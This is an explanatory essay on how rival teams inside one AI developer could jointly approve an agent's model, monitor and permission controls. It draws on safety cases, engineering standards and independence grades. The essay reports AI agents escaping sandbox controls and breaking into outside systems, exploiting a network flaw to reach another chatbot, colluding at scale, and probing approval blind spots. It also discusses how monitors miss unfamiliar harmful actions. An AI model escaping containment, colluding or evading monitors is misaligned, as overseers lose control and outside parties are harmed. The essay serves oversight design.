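# Joint safety sign-off by competing design teams inside one AI developer

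## What a joint safety sign-off is

In engineering, a sign-off is a recorded decision by named people that a system may pass to its next stage. For an AI system, that stage may be further training, use by the developer's own staff, or release to the public. A joint sign-off is a single decision of this kind about a system whose parts come from several teams. It is hardest to organise when the teams share an employer and compete as they build, because the people who know the system best then have a stake in the reviewers' conclusion.

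A component is a part that one team builds, such as an AI model or the software that monitors it. The integrated system is all the components running together as people will use them. Rival teams are teams under one employer that compete for computing power ("compute"), staff, credit or the adoption of their designs. A review board examines the safety evidence, then advises on the next stage, approves it or blocks it. A veto is the power to stop a stage, not just argue against it.

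### Three teams and one agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain the company's software. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out long tasks by running commands and using other software. Team A builds the model. Team B builds the monitor, a separate system that reads the agent's actions and raises an alarm when one looks dangerous. Team C writes the permission software, which controls which files, tools and networks the agent can reach.

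The company in the example is invented, but its division of labour follows real practice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes three safeguards for OpenAI's most capable models. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, reduces the chance of a harmful action. Monitoring catches such actions when they happen, and security measures limit what the model can access. In the example, Team A handles alignment, Team B handles monitoring and Team C handles security.

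The three teams share one pool of compute, and their members compete for a small number of promotions. Each team also has a prototype of another team's component. Team A has a monitor, Team B has written some permission software, and Team C has trained a small agent model. If the board rejects Team B's monitor, Team A can offer a replacement the same week. Safety work also uses the shared compute. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, though this varied widely between workloads. A more thorough monitor from Team B could therefore leave Team A with less compute for its model.

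But the teams also share an interest in getting the agent approved. All three get credit if it goes into use and have to wait if the board delays it. A member of Team A may therefore want the board to find fault with the monitor but still approve the agent.

One board must decide whether the combined agent can go ahead.

### The safety case

Test results alone are a poor basis for the board's decision because members must work out for themselves what the results prove. Several industries instead use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aerospace, car making and healthcare followed.

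*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and illustrates these parts with a sketch for a large language model on general release. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm even if it tries, and this claim is broken down into a list of dangerous capabilities that the model must not have. The evidence consists of test reports and the findings of outside experts who attacked the model. The scope records who can use the model and which safeguards are running. It also states that the case expires, and the developer must write a new one, once the model has improved by more than an agreed margin through further training or better tools around it. The paper does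 not claim that such a case would be sound.

Two features of the method matter for a joint decision. First, the builders bear the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe. The board cannot approve the agent just because nobody on it can find a flaw. Second, the argument must concern outcomes. Team B has to do more than list the tests it ran on the monitor. Someone has to explain why those results, together with what Teams A and C have shown, make the agent safe enough to use.

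Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers then choose "go" or "no go". One body may both review the case and make the decision, as the board does in the three-team example.

Researchers disagree about how much a safety case can show. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and they are less useful where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. The risks from an agent with access to a company's code fit that description fairly well. Feakins and colleagues accept the method but object to how AI researchers have used it. Engineers in older industries begin the case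 at the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify deploying a model that already exists. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case assembled at the end to support a decision already made.

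OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, a board that reviews an AI agent will probably be judging a less complete argument than a board in those industries would accept.

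### Arrangements that resemble joint sign-off

A company could have one reviewer approve the agent model, another the monitor and a third the permission software, then treat the three approvals as permission to run the agent. No one would then have made a decision about the agent as a whole, and each component's safety argument may rest on unchecked beliefs about the other two. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about proposals to write a separate safety case for one phase of a model's training. They argue that this loses the view of the whole system that gives safety cases their strength. They do not object to analysing components, which long safety cases often do alongside the analysis of the system.

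Peer review also resembles joint sign-off, but reviewers may only be able to advise. The sign-off belongs to whoever can stop the work by withholding approval. Engineers from Team B might read Team A's evidence, find a serious gap and write a frank report about it. If Team A's manager is free to set the report aside and continue, the engineers have given advice, and the manager holds the sign-off. Experts can also lack the final decision at the top of a company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

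Rival companies also make agreements about safety. In September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers commit to common limits on the power of their models until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His measure of power would include perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as the news report *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains. Such a pact sets common limits but leaves each company to judge its own systems. Companies can also leave a pact, unlike teams inside a single developer, and they cannot dismiss each other's reviewers or set their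 pay. Within one developer, a single chief executive may control every team's budget and every reviewer's career.

### The stages that need approval

A system may need more than one sign-off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it advances, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

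Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that further training should need approval, even though a model in training has no users. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, the company's models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise exploited a flaw in the network's address look-up service to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the exercise ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

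The next stage is internal use, when the company's staff put the model to real work outside the sealed environment in which it trained. Companies use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its computing infrastructure. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once the model leaves isolation, much more depends on alignment. In the three-team company, the board would therefore rely most on the work of Teams B and C when deciding on training, but would give Team A's model far more weight when deciding on internal use.

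The danger of internal use comes from what the model can act on. A chatbot's bad answer harms the customer who receives it, but an agent that maintains its developer's software might alter the code of the monitor that watches it or of the permission software that confines it, and later models may inherit the damage. Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems with internal use. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems appeared to be absent. Since then, laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have called on the largest developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. Outside checks have been slower to arrive. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the use of models before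 release is largely beyond the reach of current external assurance.

Companies differ in when they require approval. Google's safety framework requires a governance body to find the safety case adequate for each dangerous capability level a model has reached before external deployment or "large-scale internal deployments", according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That wording excludes small internal trials, which can still go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, used what it had learned to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored access for limited use. Some of the evidence a board would like before approving internal use may therefore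 come only from internal use.

External release adds a far larger and more varied group of users, some of whom will try to misuse the system. At this stage, OpenAI brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alarms that its monitors raised while staff were using the model. However, a release decision does not settle the question of internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside a developer as internally deployed, even if the public can use it too. A model that is safe enough for customers to use behind strict filters may need another sign-off before it gets access to the company's servers.

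### Two questions for the board

Suppose the three-team company wants to move its agent from training to internal use. The board receives evidence on the model from Team A, on the monitor from Team B and on the permission software from Team C. This may not tell the board enough about the whole system. Each team understands its own component best and has reasons to present it favorably. The engineers most able to challenge that evidence are on the other two teams, which have their own prototypes to promote. The board may also have little time to assess the evidence.

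Even if the members find a serious problem, they may not be free to say no. The company that wants the agent pays their salaries, and some may hope to work for Team A next year. An executive who has promised the agent by a certain date may also decide their bonuses.

A board can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and fixing one failure can make the other worse. Filling the board with engineers from the three teams would make it more knowledgeable, but its members would then be rivals. Members with no ties to the company could refuse more easily, but they might not know what to ask.

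No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for a single board to approve one system built by rival teams. The available evidence comes from similar cases. AI companies have published rules on who approves a model. The two US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have long experience of reviewing a rival's work. In aviation and spaceflight, employees of the builder have had to judge whether a machine was fit to fly. Researchers on auditing have studied how being paid by the party under review affects a reviewer's judgement. The mathematical theory of committees addresses only how a voting rule changes the mistakes a group makes. None of these cases matches exactly. The weapons laboratories, for example, are separate institutions, whereas Teams A, B and C answer to the same chief executive.

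## Why approving each component does not approve the system

Suppose Team B tells the board that its monitor caught 99% of dangerous actions in testing. The result applies to the working agent only if the monitor receives a record of everything the agent does, and that record comes from Team C's permission software. Team B's argument therefore rests on an interface assumption, something one component's safety argument takes for granted about another component.

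The other teams also make assumptions. Team A accepts that its model will occasionally attempt something harmful because the team expects the monitor to detect the attempt. Team C lets the agent open most of the company's files for the same reason.

Now suppose Team C stops recording actions that only read a file, because the records take up too much storage. The permission software still passes all of Team C's tests, and the monitor still passes Team B's, which use logs from before the change. But the agent can now read confidential code without the monitor receiving any sign of it. All three teams could honestly report that their components work, and the board would have approved a system whose monitor cannot detect these reads.

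### When components rely on each other

Computer scientists combine arguments about separate components through assume-guarantee reasoning, which states what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Amir Pnueli and calls it a central tool in model checking, in which software searches a design for ways it could violate its specification.

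The method is straightforward when the dependence runs in one direction. Whalen (2012) gives an aircraft example in which two flight guidance systems send data to an autopilot. Engineers first check that the conditions set for the whole system satisfy each guidance system's assumptions. They then check that these conditions and the guidance systems' guarantees satisfy the autopilot's assumptions. Finally, they check that all the guarantees together ensure that the whole system does what it should. The board could work in the same order, confirming that Team C's log is complete before relying on it to judge the monitor.

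Approving the system is harder when two components each guarantee what the other assumes. It does not follow that both guarantees hold, because "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" are both true when P and Q are both false.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny programs to show when guarantees about components do establish a guarantee about the system. One program repeatedly copies the number d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both numbers start at 0. The first program is guaranteed to keep c at 0 as long as d stays at 0, and the second is guaranteed to keep d at 0 as long as c stays at 0. Both numbers therefore stay at 0, because the first program to change its number would have to do so while the other number was still 0, which its guarantee rules out.

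Abadi and Lamport then replace "always equals 0" with "eventually equals 1". Each program still satisfies its specification, since c will become 1 if d does, and d will become 1 if c does. But when the programs run together, both numbers stay at 0 forever. Neither program fails at any particular moment, so the argument about which one fails first no longer works.

Two components can safely rely on each other's promises that something bad will never happen, provided that both promises hold at the start and each component keeps its promise until after the other has broken its own. This circular reasoning can fail for promises that something good will eventually happen.

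The three-team agent needs both sorts of promise. Team C might guarantee that the agent never gains the power to edit the monitor's code, as long as the monitor has worked properly so far. Team B might guarantee that the monitor works properly, as long as nobody has edited its code. This circular reasoning is sound because neither component can be the first to fail. But suppose Team C's software suspends a suspicious session only after staff confirm the alarm, while Team B's monitor shows staff an alarm only after the session has been suspended. Each team can test its component by simulating the other's signal, and both tests will pass, but in the integrated system the session continues and staff never see an alarm.

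Someone has to decide where to break such a circle. The software tool that Whalen describes can handle circular flows of data, but its user must choose the breaking point. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) offers a useful rule for aircraft software: no component should let another control its progress. Team B could follow this rule by alerting staff at once, whether or not the session has stopped.

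Even sound rules for combining component arguments can fail to prove some true statements about the whole system. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* found this limit in several rules that engineers had used successfully on large systems. A board that relied only on component arguments might therefore reject a safe agent. A more basic problem with AI is that these proofs need an exact specification, and nobody can write one for Team A's model, whose guarantee is only a failure rate measured in tests. The board can use assume-guarantee reasoning to find missing or circular assumptions, but it cannot expect a proof that the agent is safe.

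### Assumptions about components that fail

Rushby asked whether regulators could certify aircraft software in modules. At the time they certified each aircraft as a whole, and he used Concorde's tyres to explain why. In normal operation the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through their contact with the runway and the heat they give off after take-off. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. An engineer who studied only the normal interfaces would miss this danger, which might not exist on a different aircraft.

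Rushby concluded that certification must cover how each component behaves when others have failed. Each component therefore needs a guarantee for normal conditions and one or more weaker guarantees for abnormal ones. For example, a thrust reverser, which helps an aircraft slow down after landing, may normally use sensor data from the engine controller. It should also check that the data are recent and intact, and do something safe if they are not.

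Faults in different components must also not make each other worse. Rushby describes a "domino effect" in which a fault in one component weakens the guarantee of a second, which then makes the first worse. He proposes ranking faults and guarantees by severity. Engineers then show that a component with a fault at one level will not fall to a worse level if the components around it perform at that level or better.

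The three-team board could apply this by asking what happens when the monitor stops working. If the permission software lets the agent continue as before, the agent runs unmonitored. If the software holds every action until the monitor returns, the backlog may overload the monitor as soon as it restarts. The board would want to see how the two components recover together.

Judging a system from its components depends on the components affecting each other only in ways the engineers know about. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* requires that no other paths exist between them, even when a component is faulty or malicious. Aircraft designers enforce this separation from outside the components because they cannot rely on a failed component to maintain it.

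An AI agent is a harder case than a thrust reverser because it can search for other paths. OpenAI found that its long-running model often kept looking for ways out of its restricted environment when earlier models would have given up. It also warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots, and described how steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. Permission software that judges one action at a time could therefore meet its specification at every step and still let a harmful sequence through.

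### Multiplying failure rates

A calculation shows how much a blind spot can matter. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected harmful action in 100,000 tasks.

But Team B measured the monitor's miss rate on examples it had collected itself. Suppose a tenth of the agent's real harmful actions are of a kind those examples don't include, and the monitor always misses them. In a million tasks, the agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions. The monitor misses all 100 of the unfamiliar kind and 9 of the other 900, or 109 in total. The true rate of missed harmful actions is about 1.1 in 10,000 tasks, about eleven times the estimate.

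More generally, if the monitor always misses a share *f* of harmful actions and misses the rest at a rate *m*, its overall miss rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*. In the example, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. When *f* is much larger than *m*, improving the monitor on familiar actions hardly helps. If Team B cut *m* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the monitor would still miss about 101 harmful actions in a million tasks.

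Adding another safeguard may not help much either. Suppose the permission software blocked nine in ten harmful actions in Team C's tests. Multiplying again gives an estimate of one harmful action per million tasks getting past both safeguards. But the monitor may miss the unfamiliar actions because they look like ordinary maintenance, which the permission software has to allow. In that case all 100 get through, along with about one of the others, and the true rate is roughly a hundred times the estimate.

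Engineers multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, such as an aircraft's hydraulic systems, to estimate the chance that all of them fail. Rushby notes in *Scientific Certification* that this calculation assumes no common-mode failures, in which one overlooked design flaw disables several parts together. Human reviewers can also make correlated errors, so additional reviewers may miss the same flaw.

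Safeguards that examine different evidence are less likely to miss the same problems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents that can read the full transcript. But a developer would have to test all the safeguards on the same harmful actions to find out how often they fail together.

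Team B would have a good chance of finding its blind spot if it tested the monitor on harmful actions that Team A's agent had attempted. A random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of the unfamiliar kind. At one attempt per 1,000 tasks, collecting 30 would take around 30,000 tasks. Someone would also have to identify the harmful actions without relying on the monitor. Team B cannot run this test alone, because it needs Team A's agent and Team C's records.

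### Parts from several makers

Car makers have long bought safety-critical parts from suppliers who also sell to their competitors. A supplier may not know which car its braking controller will go into. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and designs the part to be safe if they hold. The car maker must then check those assumptions against its own vehicle. If one is false, engineers have to change the part or the car, or show that the difference does not affect safety.

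ISO 26262 also calls for a development interface agreement when a customer and a supplier share the work. The agreement records who will carry out each safety activity and what evidence the companies will give each other. This helps prevent each company from assuming that the other has run a particular test.

Railways also make separate safety arguments for a product and for its use. ASCOS, a European project on aviation safety and certification, lists two types of railway safety case, one for a "generic product" and one for a "generic application". A signalling computer that many railways could use is a generic product, and a standard level crossing design that includes the computer is a generic application. Under European signalling standards, a particular level crossing then needs its own safety case. Each case sets conditions that the next user must meet, such as a maximum time between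 inspections.

In a modular safety case, each module contains an argument that one part is safe and lists the claims it relies on from other modules. Engineers can replace a module without rewriting the whole case if the new one supports the same claims. They need a separate argument that the parts cannot affect each other outside their declared interfaces.

This gives the three-team board a way to judge replacements. If the board rejects Team B's monitor and Team A offers its own prototype, Team A has to show that the prototype supports every claim the other components relied on, not just that it scores better on Team A's own tests.

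A car maker is responsible for the whole vehicle, so it has a strong reason to look for gaps between parts. Inside an AI developer, no team has that job unless management assigns it. Team C might see the missing file records described earlier as a storage problem, while Team B might see them as a logging problem. The company could appoint an integration owner from outside the three teams to keep a list of interface assumptions. For each assumption, the list would name the team that relies on it, the team that must keep it true and the test that checks it in the integrated system. The board could refuse to consider the agent until every entry was complete.

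The comparison with cars fails on enforcement. A car maker can hold a supplier to a contract or buy from someone else, but Team B cannot sue Team C, so an interface agreement between them depends on management's willingness to enforce it.

### Evidence from AI systems

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests whether AI models that seem safe separately can do harm together. It considers an attacker with access to two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often complies. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent part of a task to the capable model and the easy but harmful part to the weaker one.

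In one experiment, researchers tested whether AI models could write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming questions with three possible flaws for each. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models available, never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B-chat, a weaker model that anyone could download, succeeded in 2% of cases when asked directly and 3.3% when the task was split in two and it did both parts. Together the two models succeeded in 43%. Splitting the task barely helped Llama alone, so nearly all of the gain came from combining the models.

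Some pairs did less well, such as Claude 3 Opus with a smaller version of Llama 2, which succeeded in only 4% of cases. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded in 24% of cases without any help, so it was hardly safe on its own. The researchers also relied on an AI model, GPT-4, to judge the programs. In a separate experiment with explicit images, however, they labelled the results themselves without knowing how each image had been made, and they found the same pattern. For images with unrealistic settings, neither model exceeded 2% alone, but together they reached 30%.

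A board that relies on separate approvals has to assume that safe components always make a safe system, and the study is a clear counterexample. This is true even though the models are now long out of date, the study concerned an outsider combining separate products, and the parts of a joint system should be safer together because they are supposed to check each other.

Jones and colleagues also suggested that many copies of one model could cause problems that a single copy would not, but did not test this. In the July 2026 exercise that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A safety argument that treated each agent as isolated would not have covered what they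 did together.

Some recent work on safety cases examines the model and its safeguards as one system. Feakins and colleagues cite a sketch of a safety case for AI control by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. AI control uses measures such as monitoring to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if it tries to. Developers test these measures by having a team of experts make the model attack them. Feakins and colleagues' own approach would begin by identifying hazardous events and then work out how to control them. For the three-team agent, one such event might be the theft of source code. This could require failures in all three components, so it might not appear in any team's separate analysis.

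OpenAI tested its long-running model together with new safeguards before restoring internal access to it. It replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. The evidence is limited because the sample was small, OpenAI graded its own results and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour. But the tasks came from the model's real work, so the test was less prone to the problem with Team B's home-made examples.

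### Changes that should void the approval

A joint approval covers particular versions of the components under particular conditions. It should lapse when a change could make one of the interface assumptions false. For the three-team agent, the board might agree on these triggers.

| Change | Assumption at risk | Evidence the board needs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A retrains the model or gives it better tools | The agent behaves like the one in the monitor's tests | The monitor's miss rate on the new agent's actions |
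| Team A adopts a training method that changes how the model reasons | The monitor can interpret the model's reasoning | A comparison of detection rates before and after |
| Team B makes the monitor slower or less sensitive | Staff can stop a session before it does serious damage | The time from a harmful action to suspension |
| Team C gives the agent access to a new tool or network | The monitor receives and understands every action | A check of the log and an attack on the integrated system |
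| The company runs many more agents at once | Agents cannot act together, and staff can handle the alarms | Tests with many agents running |
| An incident contradicts an assumption | The assumption itself | A new argument for every claim that relied on it |

Published examples of such triggers mostly concern the model. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a margin of improvement before the case expires. This margin covers a year of expected progress in the prompts and tools around the model, and further training up to a threshold of 10% of the computing power used in its initial training. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic assesses significant advances in its algorithms before using them in training, considering both their safety and whether people will still be able to monitor the model. Checking monitoring matters for a joint approval because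 a change by Team A could weaken Team B's component even if Team B changes nothing.

If every change went to the board and each team made ten a week, the board would receive 30 requests a week and would probably start approving them unread. Most changes, such as a clearer error message, do not affect any interface assumption. The company could instead run automatic tests of the integrated system after each change and refer to the board only the changes that fail a test or meet a trigger.

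Someone still has to decide whether a change meets a trigger. Team C might sincerely classify dropping some file records as routine, since only Team B knows how the monitor uses them. The team that relies on an assumption should therefore see proposed changes that might affect that assumption, and the integration owner can settle disputes. Because small changes add up, the board should compare each new version with the one it last approved, and set a date when the approval expires even if no change has met a trigger.

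The objection is strongest for the model itself. Team C can often confine a change to one part of its software, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected places. OpenAI found that training its long-running model to remember instructions better also kept it aligned for longer. Other side effects may be unwelcome, so each new version should go through the integrated tests before it goes into the agent. Team A can limit the testing by combining several improvements into one version, though some will then reach users later.

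Urgent security fixes cannot wait for a board meeting. The company could go back to the last approved combination of components, or restrict the agent's access immediately and ask the board to review the change afterwards. If it restricts access, it should still run the integrated tests the same day, because a persistent model may respond to a blocked route by looking for another one.

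## What independence means when reviewer and builder share an employer

Nearly everyone who understands the three-team company's agent well enough to review it works for the company. Whether these people can approve it independently depends partly on what "independent" means. Broadly, reviewers are independent when their judgement doesn't depend on the people they are reviewing. Engineers who check critical software distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence, because a reviewer can have one without the others.

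### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The definitions come from IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation. Verification means checking that software matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. An annex to the 2004 edition sets out the three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2005).

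Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in building the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, which helps them notice errors that people close to the work overlook. They also use their own testing tools. If they have to share a tool with the builders, they first check that it doesn't hide errors. For example, if reviewers in the three-team company test the agent using Team C's logs, and those logs omit file reads, the reviewers will miss the reads too, even if they've formed their own understanding of the system.

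Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a different organisation from the builders and the programme's managers. The reviewers choose what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the builders and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the builders' approval first.

Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. Otherwise a team short of money or time can take it from the review.

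A safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center once had managerial but not financial independence from the Space Shuttle programme. It reported to the centre's director, not to the programme, according to *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 National Academies report on the Shuttle's software. But the programme partly funded the office's software reviews, so the programme's managers could influence how much reviewing the office did.

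All three definitions describe the organisation that carries out the review but don't mention the reviewer's salary, bonus or shares, which may matter more in an AI company than the review budget. Appearances can matter too. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, Malaysian government guidance based on the 2012 edition of the standard, calls for all three kinds of independence "both in reality and perceptions".

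### Stricter grades for greater risks

IEEE describes five common arrangements. In the "classical" one, a separate organisation reviews the work and has all three kinds of independence. Regulations and standards generally require this when a software error could cause deaths or the loss of a mission. In the "modified" arrangement, the reviewers report to the main contractor, which also does some of the development, so their managerial independence is weaker. "Integrated" reviewers have their own management and budget but work beside the builders every day, which speeds up feedback but puts their fresh viewpoint at risk.

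The other two use the developer's own staff. "Internal" reviewers preferably did not build the software, but IEEE considers all three kinds of independence compromised. The reviewers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the builders, their colleagues may press them to be lenient, and the development group controls their budget. The advantage is that they already know the system. "Embedded" reviewers, who mainly check that the builders follow procedures, have the least independence. The IEEE term is confusing here because an "embedded" assessor at an AI company usually means an outsider who works inside the company.

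IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, ties independence to risk more directly. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with the highest level for functions whose failure would be worst. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted its scale for US mines, using three levels:

- At SIL 1, where a failure might cause an injury that needs no emergency treatment, an independent person can assess the system. This is someone with no direct responsibility for the work under review.
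- At SIL 2, where the injury might be serious, they recommend either an independent person or an independent department.
- At SIL 3, where a failure might threaten lives, one independent person is no longer enough. The assessor should be an independent department or a third party.

IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation at SIL 4. At intermediate levels it lists two grades of independence, and the choice depends on the circumstances, according to the table reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. Sammarco and Fries list reasons to choose the stricter grade, including complexity, new technology, inexperience with similar designs and lack of a service history. A new AI agent would meet all of these conditions.

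The car industry's ISO 26262 also grades independence by risk, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electronics industry association. The lowest full grade requires the reviewer to be someone other than the person who produced the work. The middle grade requires a reviewer from another team who does not report to the same direct superior. The top grade requires a reviewer from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and authority to release the product. For the overall safety assessment, the standard requires the middle grade at the second-highest risk level and the top grade at the highest.

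According to the engineering company ABB, IEC 61511, the version of the IEC standard for chemical plants and similar sites, is more relaxed and requires the same independence of the assessor at every SIL.

The standards also differ over whether a shared employer rules out the top grade. Sammarco and Fries accept a division or subsidiary of the same company as a "third party" if its management and resources are separate. Under an IEC note reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a company with a skilled and separately managed safety organisation may also be able to use it where the standard calls for an independent organisation. The National Academies would still class a review by the developing company as internal, and warn that the pressures of profit and expediency remain.

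In their own example of the classical arrangement, however, the builder and reviewer share an employer. For its Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software and another verify it. The National Academies judged that this kept the two groups' management, money and technical work separate. But the Navy was also the customer, so its own submarines would carry any error the reviewers missed, whereas an AI company can sell a flawed agent to someone else.

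### Where the three-team reviewers stand

Suppose an engineer from Team A reviews Team B's monitor. She did not build it, so she counts as an independent person, and perhaps as a member of an independent department if the two teams have separate management. Her team's rival prototype gives her a motive to be harsh, but that motive does not make her less independent under the standards.

Now suppose the board asks her to judge the whole agent. She helped build its model, so she no longer qualifies as an independent person, and neither does anyone else from the three teams. The engineers could independently review each other's components, but not the system those components form.

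The table places the candidates for the board on both scales.

| Reviewer | IEC 61508 grade | Nearest IEEE 1012 arrangement | Who could put pressure on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A engineer judging only the monitor | Independent person or department | Internal | Team A's manager |
| Engineer from any of the three teams judging the whole agent | None | None, since the reviewer helped build it | The engineer's own manager |
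| Integration owner from outside the teams | Independent person | Internal | The executive in charge of the agent |
| Company safety department | Independent department | Internal | The chief executive |
| Division with its own management and resources | Possibly an independent organisation | Internal, or close to classical if fully separate | The chief executive and directors |
| Outside organisation | Independent organisation | Classical or integrated | Whoever renews its contract |

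If a failure of the agent could threaten lives, the IEC scale would rule out relying on the integration owner alone. At the highest level, only an outside organisation or a truly separate division would qualify. But the US Air Force told the National Academies that the farther reviewers were from a development team's daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the team. The Air Force also found that having capable reviewers encouraged developers to do better work.

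### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could object that these grades do not matter much as long as the same company pays everyone. The argument runs as follows:

1. An employer controls a reviewer's pay, promotion and dismissal.
2. Such control bends even honest judgement.
3. No internal rule removes it.
4. Therefore employees cannot give independent approval.

The conclusion follows only if independence is all or nothing. If independence comes in degrees, as the engineering standards assume, the sceptic must also show that the control a company still has over an employee, after doing its best to limit it, is enough to make that employee's approval worthless.

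The claim about the employer's control is true of almost any job, but people within a company have different interests, so it matters which of them holds that control. Team A's manager may lose a bonus if the board rejects the agent. The company's directors are under less pressure from the deadline, and some have no operational job there to protect.

Corporate governance already has a role based on this difference. Internal auditors check whether a company manages its risks properly, and they report directly to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should adopt the practice, and cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. He also warns that senior managers can capture the auditors. An auditor who hopes to run a product team still has reason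 to keep its managers happy. Reporting to the board also would not by itself give auditors the authority or expertise to approve an AI agent, because their usual job is to examine how the company manages risk.

### Reviewers who own shares

Owning shares in the company can influence a safety reviewer even if no manager applies pressure. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or similar rights whose value rises and falls with the company's, so a reviewer may gain financially when a launch goes ahead.

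Suppose a member of the three-team board owns shares worth $2 million. If the board approves the agent and all goes well, the shares rise by 10% and she gains $200,000. If the agent causes a disaster, the shares become worthless and she loses $2 million. If the board refuses, the shares keep their current value. If the probability of disaster is *p*, she gains on average from approval when 200,000 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 2,000,000 × *p*, which is true whenever *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

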